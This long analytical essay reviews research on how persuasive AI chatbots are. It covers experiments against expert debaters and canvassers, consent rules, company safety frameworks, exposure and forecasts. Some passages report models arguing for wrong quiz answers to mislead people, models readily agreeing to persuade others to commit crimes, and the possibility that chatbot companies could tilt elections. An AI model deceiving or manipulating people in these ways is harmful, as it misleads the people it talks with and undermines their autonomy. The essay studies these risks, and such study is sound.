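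Newer rules cover companion chatbots. Since November 2025, New York has required companion services to remind users that they aren't talking with a person and to have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and adds regular break reminders for children. Neither law stops a company from testing which version of a companion brings people back most often. China's internet regulator came closer to restricting the training data. Its December 2025 draft rules for human-like chatbots, a version of which it has since adopted, required providers to get users' separate consent before training on their conversations.

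Disclosure rules can still affect persuasion, as the sharp fall in purchases in Luo, Tong and colleagues' sales calls suggests.

### Whether careful actors collect the least

The differences between these rules raise the worry that the most careful actors could know the least about what persuades people. Researchers who follow the rules ask for consent, pay participants and avoid harm. Companies collect far more data without asking, and criminals can measure outcomes that no ethics committee would allow.

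| Who ran it | What people agreed to | Who reviewed it | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | A paid study, with informed consent | Three boards | 76,977 participants in about five months |
| Zurich researchers | Nothing | A committee whose advice wasn't binding | More than 1,000 comments in four months |
| Facebook | Its terms of service | Nobody independent | 689,003 users in one week |
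| Fortra's phishing exercises | Whatever their employer had arranged | The employer | 13.9 million simulated messages |
| Criminals | Nothing | Nobody | Unknown |

The argument is right about clicks and attention, since platforms collect more of that data in an hour than a university could in a year, but it is much weaker for opinions. Publicly funded researchers ran the largest published experiments on whether AI changes people's minds, with participants' consent, and the data are public. Nobody has shown that a platform has similar data, and most companies have no reason to ask users what they believed before and after an interaction.

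The criminals' advantage is also smaller than it looks, because the payments they observe are rare and noisy.

Published work gives an incomplete picture, however, because companies choose which experiments to report. A chatbot company could estimate opinions from millions of conversations without telling anyone. The comparison therefore shows that researchers can collect data on a large scale with consent, but not that careful researchers are ahead of companies.

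The rules are a minor obstacle for developers who want opinion labels, because the laws described here allow paid studies with consent. They put much stronger limits on learning how to take people's money, or how to change the minds of people who haven't agreed to listen.

### Stricter rules and what they would hide

The case for stricter rules starts from autonomy. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told The Post (2025) that deception can be justified in research of high social value, but that consent underpins respect for people as individuals. That respect arguably should not depend on whether a university or a company runs the experiment. Facebook's users knew as little about their experiment as the Reddit users did about theirs. The EU's harm threshold also leaves companies wide legal room to refine manipulation that does each person only a little damage.

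Opponents fear that stricter rules would keep the public from learning what companies already know. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer defended the Facebook study and, according to *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet*, urged scientists to do more such research with Facebook. If a company would run its tests anyway, punishing it for publishing the results mostly encourages it to keep them secret. Public knowledge of AI persuasion depends heavily on a few research groups, and rules that made their work harder without affecting companies would widen the gap between what companies know and what the public knows.

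The first position is strongest against companies and the second against extra restrictions on universities, so they conflict less than they seem to. Requiring companies to submit experiments on their users' opinions to outside review, and to publish the results, would address much of both. Loosening the rules for academics would gain little, since the Zurich team collected so few labels by working in secret. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research argued similarly in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, calling the Zurich experiment unethical while defending public-interest experiments done openly.

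Data would be hardest to collect ethically from people who aren't expecting persuasion at that moment. One reader of Retraction Watch, citing the philosopher Sissela Bok, suggested asking a community in advance whether it would accept a certain kind of deception, without saying when it would happen. Phishing exercises already work roughly this way. The reader suspected that the forum's members would have refused, but researchers could recruit volunteers who agree to meet undisclosed AI persuaders at some point over several months, and so measure persuasion in something close to ordinary life. These volunteers may be warier than most people, though.

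## Persuasive gains that needed no persuasion signal

Some people think AI becomes more persuasive simply by getting better at general tasks. If so, the difficulty of collecting persuasion data matters much less.

The best evidence for this view comes from four experiments that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees. The researchers did not train the AI persuaders, which were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, but only gave them instructions. In the three experiments on opinions, they instructed the models to persuade by providing information.

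### AI against expert persuaders

Each persuadee discussed one of ten UK policy questions, such as whether to raise the state pension age, without knowing whether they were talking with a person or a machine. The AI shifted their views more than any group of human persuaders did. The table shows what each group had learned about its own persuasiveness before the test.

| Human persuaders | Feedback on their own persuasiveness | Effect on opinions | AI's lead |
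|---|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen crowd workers | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 top performers from a tournament | Only whether they had advanced | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | None, though each held about five practice conversations | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | None during the experiment | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | The shift in each of their earlier conversations | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

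All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. They competed for a top prize of £1,000 and could earn a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI.

The researchers also estimated each persuader's effect separately, because an average can hide an exceptional individual. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 percentage points, below the AI's average of 13.9. Their method pulls each estimate towards the group's average, which is sensible with only 8 to 25 conversations per person but would also hide an exceptionally persuasive individual. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 persuaders scored significantly above the AI, fewer than chance alone would produce if everyone were equally good.

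The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. A fundraiser usually learns within minutes whether someone will give, so the canvassers had received far more feedback than the debaters. Yet in text conversations about policy, they did no better than the tournament's best amateurs.

Raising money was closer to the canvassers' usual work. In the fourth experiment, persuadees could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm's team had raised £824,297 between 2016 and 2023. People who talked with the AI gave 14.7p more than people who talked with a canvasser. The first version of the paper, which Clark summarized, reported a gap of 10.8p. But canvassers normally work face to face, and many of their skills may not carry over to typing.

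### What the coaching changed

Coaching raised the debaters' effect by only 1.0 pp, which was not statistically significant (p = .20). The coaching tool gave them their earlier scores, showed them what the AI would have said at any point, and let them practise against it.

The debaters did change how they argued. Their messages grew by 19%, to about 60 words, and they made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation, roughly 4.6 instead of 3. The unrestricted AI made about 37. A line through the uncoached debaters and the AI gives a gain of about 1.3 pp for each doubling of claims, so the extra claims should have added about 0.8 pp. The debaters may therefore have gained about as much as their new style allowed, and typing speed kept them from going further.

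The result is only weak evidence that feedback is useless, because the debaters' scores were mostly noise. The researchers also had no group of debaters who returned without coaching, so they can't separate the effect of coaching from that of practice or six weeks' notice of the issues.

People can learn conversational skills from feedback that identifies what to change. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), an AI coach gave people personal feedback on specific behaviours, such as encouraging the other person to elaborate and giving less advice. In the next two conversations, 21.6% improved by more than measurement error could explain, and only 0.4% got worse. But the experiment measured the kinds of behaviour the coach taught, and improving those is much easier than changing someone else's opinion on a topic like the pension age.

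A model in training can also learn from tens of thousands of labelled conversations, whereas a debater had only 18, and its messages need not be limited to 60 words. The coaching experiment shows that people learn little from a small amount of noisy feedback, but it provides almost no evidence about what a model would learn from a large amount.

### Length and speed

The elite debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds on each. The AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. At the debaters' pace, a reply of that length would take nearly nine minutes.

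To test whether this difference explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used the restricted AI described earlier, which waited about 92 seconds before replying and wrote about 51 words. The restriction reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 pp, leaving it level with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0, interval −1.7 to +1.6). Persuadees also rated its arguments about 12 points weaker out of 100, and their ratings of how much they had learned fell by about the same amount. Their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only half as much.

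The researchers conclude that the AI is more persuasive than people because it gives more information. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). After controlling for the number of claims, they found no significant difference in effect between human and AI persuaders. In their earlier experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found a weaker link, with claims accounting for 44% of the explainable differences.

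Throughput is well established as a cause because the researchers randomly assigned the restriction. The role of facts is less certain. With 13 data points, the 89% could plausibly be as low as two thirds, and groups that made more claims also wrote more words and replied faster. The restricted AI doesn't fit the pattern well. It made about 12 claims per conversation, more than twice as many as the coached debaters, and should have beaten them by nearly 2 pp if only claims mattered. The restriction also reduced the AI's persuasiveness by about twice as much as its lost claims would predict. Long replies may persuade partly by looking thorough, and waiting a minute and a half for each short message may have bored people.

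At human length and speed, commercial models with no known training in persuasion did as well as coached champions.

### Whether the instruction was a hidden signal

The models still relied on some persuasion data, because the researchers had used measured attitude change to choose the instruction. It had performed best of the eight that Hackenburg and colleagues tested earlier. The fundraising instruction, to explain what a donation would achieve, came from the petition experiments. In both cases, people used the measurements only once, to choose a few sentences, which takes far less work than training a model.

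In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested whether the choice of instruction matters. Their August 2025 experiment had four commercial models try to persuade nearly 13,000 Americans on immigration and the minimum wage. Half of the chatbots received the same information instruction and half were simply told to persuade. Averaged over the models, the plain instruction did about as well. It raised the share of people on the chatbot's side by 21.0 points on immigration and 13.3 on the minimum wage, against 19.6 and 13.9 for the information instruction.

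The best instruction differed by model. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 moved 17.1% of people with the plain instruction and 12.7% with the information one, while the other three models did slightly better with the information one. A developer who took the best instruction from one experiment and used it on a different model could therefore make that model less persuasive, and would need new measurements to find out. Even so, every model persuaded well when simply asked to.

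Those models also beat a real campaign advertisement. On immigration, the chatbots moved 20.3% of people to their side, compared with 13.5% for the advertisement. In an earlier experiment in a similar setting, an older Claude model showed no significant advantage over campaign advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the improvement to recent gains in general ability. But people spent much longer with the AI, because the advertisement lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots typically wrote 614 words over seven turns.

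The persuasiveness ranking of the four models also fits the explanation poorly. xAI had reported that Grok 4 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a broad test of expert knowledge, yet Grok 4 was the least persuasive overall. Claude models were the most persuasive in this experiment and, according to Clark, in the one with debaters and canvassers. General ability probably sets a minimum standard, and something in each company's post-training then makes a difference of several points.

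#### What user approval may have taught them

Companies train their models partly on people's judgments of which answers are better, and those judgments could act as an indirect persuasion signal. People may prefer answers that sound confident and thorough, and a model that learned to write such answers would also become more convincing, even if nobody had measured whether it changed anyone's mind.

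The AI's lead over human persuaders, though, was 8.7 percentage points among persuadees who were fairly opposed to its position (the 25th percentile of starting views) and 3.7 points among those who were fairly favourable (the 75th). Training on approval teaches models to agree with users, which does not help them persuade opponents, so a model that had learned only to agree would not be expected to do best with that group. Opponents also have more room to move, however.

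Only the companies know how they trained these models, so outside researchers can't tell from the finished products whether people's approval made them persuasive. Researchers could take an open-source model at successive stages of its post-training, before and after it learned from people's preferences, and give each version the same instruction. Detecting a difference of 2 percentage points would take about 1,600 conversations per version. If the model were already as persuasive before it learned from preferences, approval would be an unlikely source of its skill.

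### Earlier contests with paid persuaders

AI models only recently became more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies found by May 2025, with 17,422 participants in total. On average, models and people were about equally persuasive (a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, p = .53), but results varied widely between studies. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message, which gives a model no chance to keep adding information, so some of the AI's later gain comes from moving to conversation.

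One of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), paid its human persuaders when people chose the answer they had argued for. It gave 888 people a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question and money for correct ones. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

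Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer a human persuader argued for 59.9% of the time. Most of the gap came from wrong answers, which people accepted 45.7% of the time from Claude and 35.4% of the time from human persuaders. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, compared with 55.1% when Claude argued for wrong answers and 62.4% when a person did. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 had no significant lead over human persuaders overall, although it was better at arguing for wrong answers. This comparison is less reliable because its human results came from the first experiment.

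Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14, a difference similar to the one between AI and debaters a year later. But when Liu and colleagues compared several features of the messages at once, length no longer clearly explained Claude's advantage. Only Claude's use of words of complete certainty, such as "completely", clearly explained any of it, and that accounted for just 1.4 points of a nearly 8-point gap. This analysis was exploratory, and confident wording may be correlated with other things the researchers didn't measure. Still, it suggests that information isn't the only way a general-purpose model becomes persuasive.

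Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, from about 13 points on the first question to roughly 4 on the last, while human persuaders' performance stayed steady. The decline came mainly on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers stayed confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they accepted its later suggestions less often (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). Resisting a human persuader had no such effect.

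### Where training on persuasion could still help

These experiments show that a model doesn't need a persuasion signal to beat skilled people in a text chat, but not how much more persuasive a signal would make it. The 0.63 pp that commercial models gained from a reward model is probably a lower bound, as explained earlier.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues published 24 example conversations and withheld the rest under a UK AI Security Institute policy. One reason they give is that conversations labelled with their persuasive effect could be used to train persuasion models.

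The conditions of the experiments also favoured fast writers. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared answers or start typing before the other person had replied. They may do better in person, where rapport counts for more, though other experiments give this only limited support, since video persuades only slightly better than text. The persuadees were paid to read, whereas people at home may not read 294 words from a stranger and may give more weight to a friend.

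General skill looks weakest in longer relationships. The quiz takers started discounting an AI that had tried to mislead them after only a few questions, and Claude's training had not rewarded it for keeping their trust over a whole quiz. A developer who wanted a model to persuade people over months of contact would have to measure that trust, and nobody has published an experiment showing that a model learns to keep it on its own.

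## What the evidence implies for forecasts of persuasive AI

The four views about feedback lead to different forecasts, and by October 2026 there are enough measurements for a rough check of each.

| View | What it predicts | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion lacks fast feedback | Slower progress than in mathematics and code, and almost none since GPT-4o | Slower progress, but more than none |
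| Feedback is plentiful | Large gains wherever developers train on results | 2.32 pp for open-source models, 0.63 pp for commercial ones, 3% to 7% in advertising |
| Fast signals measure the wrong thing | Opinion scores rise, but behaviour and lasting belief don't follow | Signatures and donations rose too, but most of the opinion change faded |
| Something else sets the limit | AI levels off near skilled humans, or improves in step with general ability | AI passed skilled humans in text chats, and general ability ranks the leading models poorly |

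The sceptics were right about the pace of progress in AI persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le note that between June 2024 and December 2025 the best models' score on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from 1% to 41%. Scores on a benchmark of real software repairs rose from 32% to 65%. No measure of persuasion has risen nearly as fast. The comparison with mathematics slightly overstates the gap, because the makers of a hard test choose problems just beyond what current models can solve, so scores start near zero and have more room to rise.

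### Measured effects by model date

The sceptics' other claim, that persuasion has stood still since 2024, is harder to defend.

| Model | Version or test date | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 version | 8.6 pp |
| Grok-3 | Early 2025 | 9.1 pp |
| GPT-4.5 | Early 2025 | 10.5 pp |
| GPT-4o | March 2025 version | 11.8 pp |
| Average of several leading models | Tested from October 2025 | 13.9 pp |

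The first four figures come from Hackenburg and colleagues, and the last from the first two experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Taken at face value, the effect grew by about 60% in under two years. But the last row comes from experiments that differed in ways that could raise or lower the result:

- The newer models always had the instruction to give information, while the older figures average over eight instructions, some of them worse than simply asking the model to persuade.
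- Debaters chose the ten issues because they expected to argue them well. The older conversations covered 707 issues.
- The newer conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, against an average of nine.
- The newer control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, and not all of the older control groups did.

The information instruction alone could explain most of the final step. In the older experiments it produced 10.6 pp, about 13% more than the average condition's 9.4 pp. If it had helped the March 2025 GPT-4o by the same proportion, that model would have reached about 13.3 pp. Newer models, chosen issues and longer conversations would then together account for only 0.6 pp.

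Models also varied around the average. Clark lists Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 as the strongest persuaders, followed by a group that includes both GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-5.4. Newer models therefore weren't reliably more persuasive, and which company made a model seems to have mattered at least as much as its release date.

Comparisons within one experiment are more trustworthy. In the experiment that tested the two versions of GPT-4o, the later version was 3.15 percentage points more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le's experiments in August and November 2025 allow another check, because both included Grok 4. On the minimum wage, the three rival models in August won over an average of 1.2 percentage points more people than Grok 4. In November, the rivals' successors (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5) won over 4.2 points more. A gain of 3 points in three months would be fast, but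 its standard error is about 2 points. The November chatbots also argued only against people's existing views, which may suit some models better than others.

The same team's comparison with campaign videos seems to show a bigger jump. The older chatbots in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) only matched such videos, while later ones beat them. However, the researchers had told the older chatbots to listen actively, build rapport and write simply, and these typically wrote fewer than half as many words as the later ones. Listening-first instructions did worse than a plain request in Hackenburg and colleagues' data, so part of the jump may come from dropping those instructions.

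### Between code and slow judgments

Persuasion seems to fall between coding, where automatic scoring allows practice to continue indefinitely, and questions that take years to settle. Persuasion scores are noisy, but a developer can buy them within minutes.

Progress on such a skill should come in steps. Somebody pays for a large experiment that finds an effective instruction or reward model, and persuasiveness rises once by the size of the effect. Anyone who reads the paper can then use the discovery at almost no cost, but persuasiveness changes little until somebody pays for another large experiment. The information instruction (+2.29 pp) and the reward model for open-source models (+2.32 pp) both look like such steps.

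Some methods of making AI more persuasive may not keep working. In Chen, Kalla and Le's November experiment, GPT-5 won over 20.4% of people when asked only to persuade, but 11.0% when instructed to use information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better with the information instruction (20.3% against 17.4%). Without that instruction, GPT-5 urged people to take concrete actions unusually often. These appeals were associated with larger shifts in opinion, though people who were already changing their minds may have prompted more of them.

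The strongest evidence against the step account is OpenAI's unexplained update to GPT-4o, which brought a larger gain than either deliberate step, perhaps without anyone paying for a persuasion experiment. A company could also avoid the stop-start pattern by estimating users' opinions from their ordinary conversations, if those estimates were accurate enough.

#### How high the steps could go

An average shift of 13.9 points is about a quarter of the 50 points that someone who starts at 50 out of 100 can move towards the persuader, so the rating scale leaves plenty of room for larger shifts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, 48% of people who initially opposed the AI's position ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with human persuaders.

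Writing more can't make the AI much more persuasive, however. Its replies came to about 1,900 words per conversation, which takes around eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Twice as many words would take 16 minutes to read, but the conversation lasted only 14. Based on the earlier estimate of 1.3 pp for each doubling of the number of claims, even someone who read it all would be persuaded only slightly more. Further gains would have to come from better arguments, and researchers know much less about how to train for those.

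AI persuasion could also hit a ceiling if listeners learn to discount what an AI tells them, but there is little sign of this so far. When Chen, Kalla and colleagues had a chatbot identify itself as either a person or an AI, the effects were practically identical. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied. These were single conversations with strangers, and people may grow more suspicious after many conversations.

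### Two projections

The range of possible outcomes depends on what drives the gains. The projections in the table start from 13.9 pp and look three years ahead. In the first two rows, the compute used in the largest training runs is assumed to grow fivefold each year, or 125-fold over three years. In the other rows, a developer is assumed to carry out one round of post-training for persuasion each year.

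| Assumption | Gain after three years | Resulting effect |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone, at the trend for all models (1.59 pp per tenfold) | 3.3 pp | 17.2 pp |
| Compute alone, at the trend for commercial models (0.32 pp per tenfold) | 0.7 pp | 14.6 pp |
| Three rounds, each as good as the reward model was for commercial models | 1.9 pp | 15.8 pp |
| Three rounds, each as good as it was for open-source models | 7.0 pp | 20.9 pp |
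| Three rounds, each as large as the gap between the two GPT-4o versions | 9.5 pp | 23.4 pp |
| The same, but each round half as good as the last | 5.5 pp | 19.4 pp |

The compute trend has a mixed record of predicting differences among commercial models. Using outside estimates of compute, it predicts that GPT-4.5 would be 1.2 pp more persuasive than the August 2024 GPT-4o, and Grok-3 1.7 pp more persuasive. The measured differences were 1.9 and 0.4 pp. The trend predicts no difference between the two versions of GPT-4o, but the largest measured difference was between them. The compute needed for each further point also rises steeply.

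Money is much less of a limit in the post-training rows. Confirming a gain of 0.63 pp between two versions of a chatbot takes about 32,000 conversations, which cost £57,000 in wages. Confirming a gain a quarter that size would cost £910,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. But a second round of post-training might not produce a gain to confirm. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments don't show that it would add as much as the first, and the small gain for commercial models suggests it would add less. The halving row therefore seems more realistic than the constant ones, though the rate of decline is a guess.

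All of these figures measure opinions minutes after a paid conversation. If 15% of an effect remains after ten months, as in the only long follow-up, the 8.8 pp difference between the lowest and highest rows would shrink to 1.3 pp.

### Published forecasts

In a 2023 post that *AI out-persuades expert humans* cites, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disagreed with the sceptics and expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". AI has reached superhuman persuasion if that means beating champion debaters in a short text chat. But Chen, Kalla and Le describe the same generation of models as increasingly superhuman in mathematics and coding, so persuasion hardly came first. No experiment has come close to showing superhuman persuasion in the stronger sense of talking almost anybody into almost anything.

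Barnes's 2021 estimates are also mostly unresolved. An average shift of 13.9 points that mostly disappears within months falls far short of her "highly competent persuader", which can win a forewarned stranger's trust for days. Her higher estimates concerned companions and assistants that people use for months, which the opinion experiments have barely studied. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about getting people to act against their own interests is also untested.

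Chen, Kalla and colleagues were more cautious in May 2025, judging that chatbots posed no substantially greater threat to democracy through mass persuasion than existing campaign methods. They added that new models could change this quickly. Three months later, their next experiment found chatbots more persuasive than campaign advertisements. They revised only their judgment about what happens once a person is listening, and their judgment about reaching people still stands.

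### How company and government frameworks treat persuasion

AI companies disagree about whether to include persuasion in their published frameworks, which name the dangerous abilities they will test for. OpenAI used to include it. According to Chen, Kalla and colleagues, the company rated its o1 model a medium risk for political persuasion, based mainly on how persuasive raters thought the messages were. Perceived persuasiveness rarely correlates with actual changes of opinion, so the rating was little evidence of whether o1 could change people's opinions.

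In April 2025 OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the risks from the abilities it tracks most closely to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

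Persuasion clearly meets the criterion of measurability, since a little over a hundred people are enough to show that a good chatbot can persuade. It does worse on irreversibility because most of the opinion change fades, although a shift just before a close vote could have permanent results. OpenAI's framework still includes social engineering in one place, as part of "long-range autonomy", an ability OpenAI studies but doesn't yet track. That category covers models that carry out long sequences of harmful actions without human direction.

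The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion isn't even among the abilities OpenAI studies for possible tracking. He thinks OpenAI treats it as an ordinary, reversible problem and doubts it will remain one. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was milder, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules.

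OpenAI was still relying on its April 2025 framework on 1 September 2026, when *Path to Astra* announced that a new model had reached the company's highest level of cyber risk. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a rewrite is under way. Cyberattacks prompted it, so there is no particular reason to expect persuasion to return to the framework.

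Google DeepMind, by contrast, has a threshold for harmful manipulation in its own framework. *AI out-persuades expert humans* cites that framework and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* among warnings that AI able to out-persuade experts could be highly disruptive. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also keeps persuasion as a risk area, and found that nearly all the models it covers changed the listener's decision more than half the time. But the listener was another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and simulated listeners are a poor guide to how much people change their minds.

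Frameworks built around models' abilities can also overlook their willingness to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that many leading models readily agreed to persuade others to commit crimes. In the later round of tests, GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini models had got worse. Models almost never refuse to argue about ordinary politics. Across Chen, Kalla and Le's two experiments, a chatbot declined to argue its side in only one conversation.

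### Exposure

A conversation with an AI can persuade only the people who have it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues use the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because they pay participants to receive the message.

To measure the first step, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms offering $1 for a chat with a political chatbot. Of 8,253 people who saw one, 73 wrote at least two messages, or about 0.9%. The researchers assumed that 5% of those who talked would still hold a changed opinion a month later, in line with their experiments. Showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would then persuade

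130,000,000 × 0.0088 × 0.05 ≈ 57,000 people.

Making the chatbot three times as persuasive would raise that to about 172,000, while getting 10% of people to talk with the original version would raise it to 650,000. So we can infer little about influence on an election from improvements in persuasiveness alone.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that a chatbot cost between $48 and $74 per person persuaded, depending on how they found participants, against $100 for video advertising on YouTube. The chatbot's advantage depends on their assumption that only 1% of the advertisements' survey effect survives in ordinary life, while all of the chatbot's does. When they asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners what share survives for video advertisements, the answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Using that median for the advertisements would bring their cost down to about $7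 per person persuaded, less than a sixth of the chatbot's. Hewitt and colleagues found a similar shrinkage using television data, which gives the 1% figure some support, but there is no comparable evidence for assuming that the chatbot's effect doesn't shrink.

Finding people to talk to is mostly a problem for groups that don't run a popular chatbot. The leading chatbots already had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025, so the companies that run them don't have to advertise for conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans* raises the possibility that these companies could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A forecast for a campaign or a foreign government therefore depends mainly on how many people it can get to talk to its AI, while a forecast for an AI company depends more on what the company chooses to do and whether anyone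 would notice.

Social engineers face a different limit, because they can email people who never chose to hear from them. A criminal can also profit from a tiny share of those who read the message. Spam filters, banks and staff training probably restrict the damage more than the difficulty of reaching people does, and a modest improvement in the messages could matter much sooner than it would in politics.
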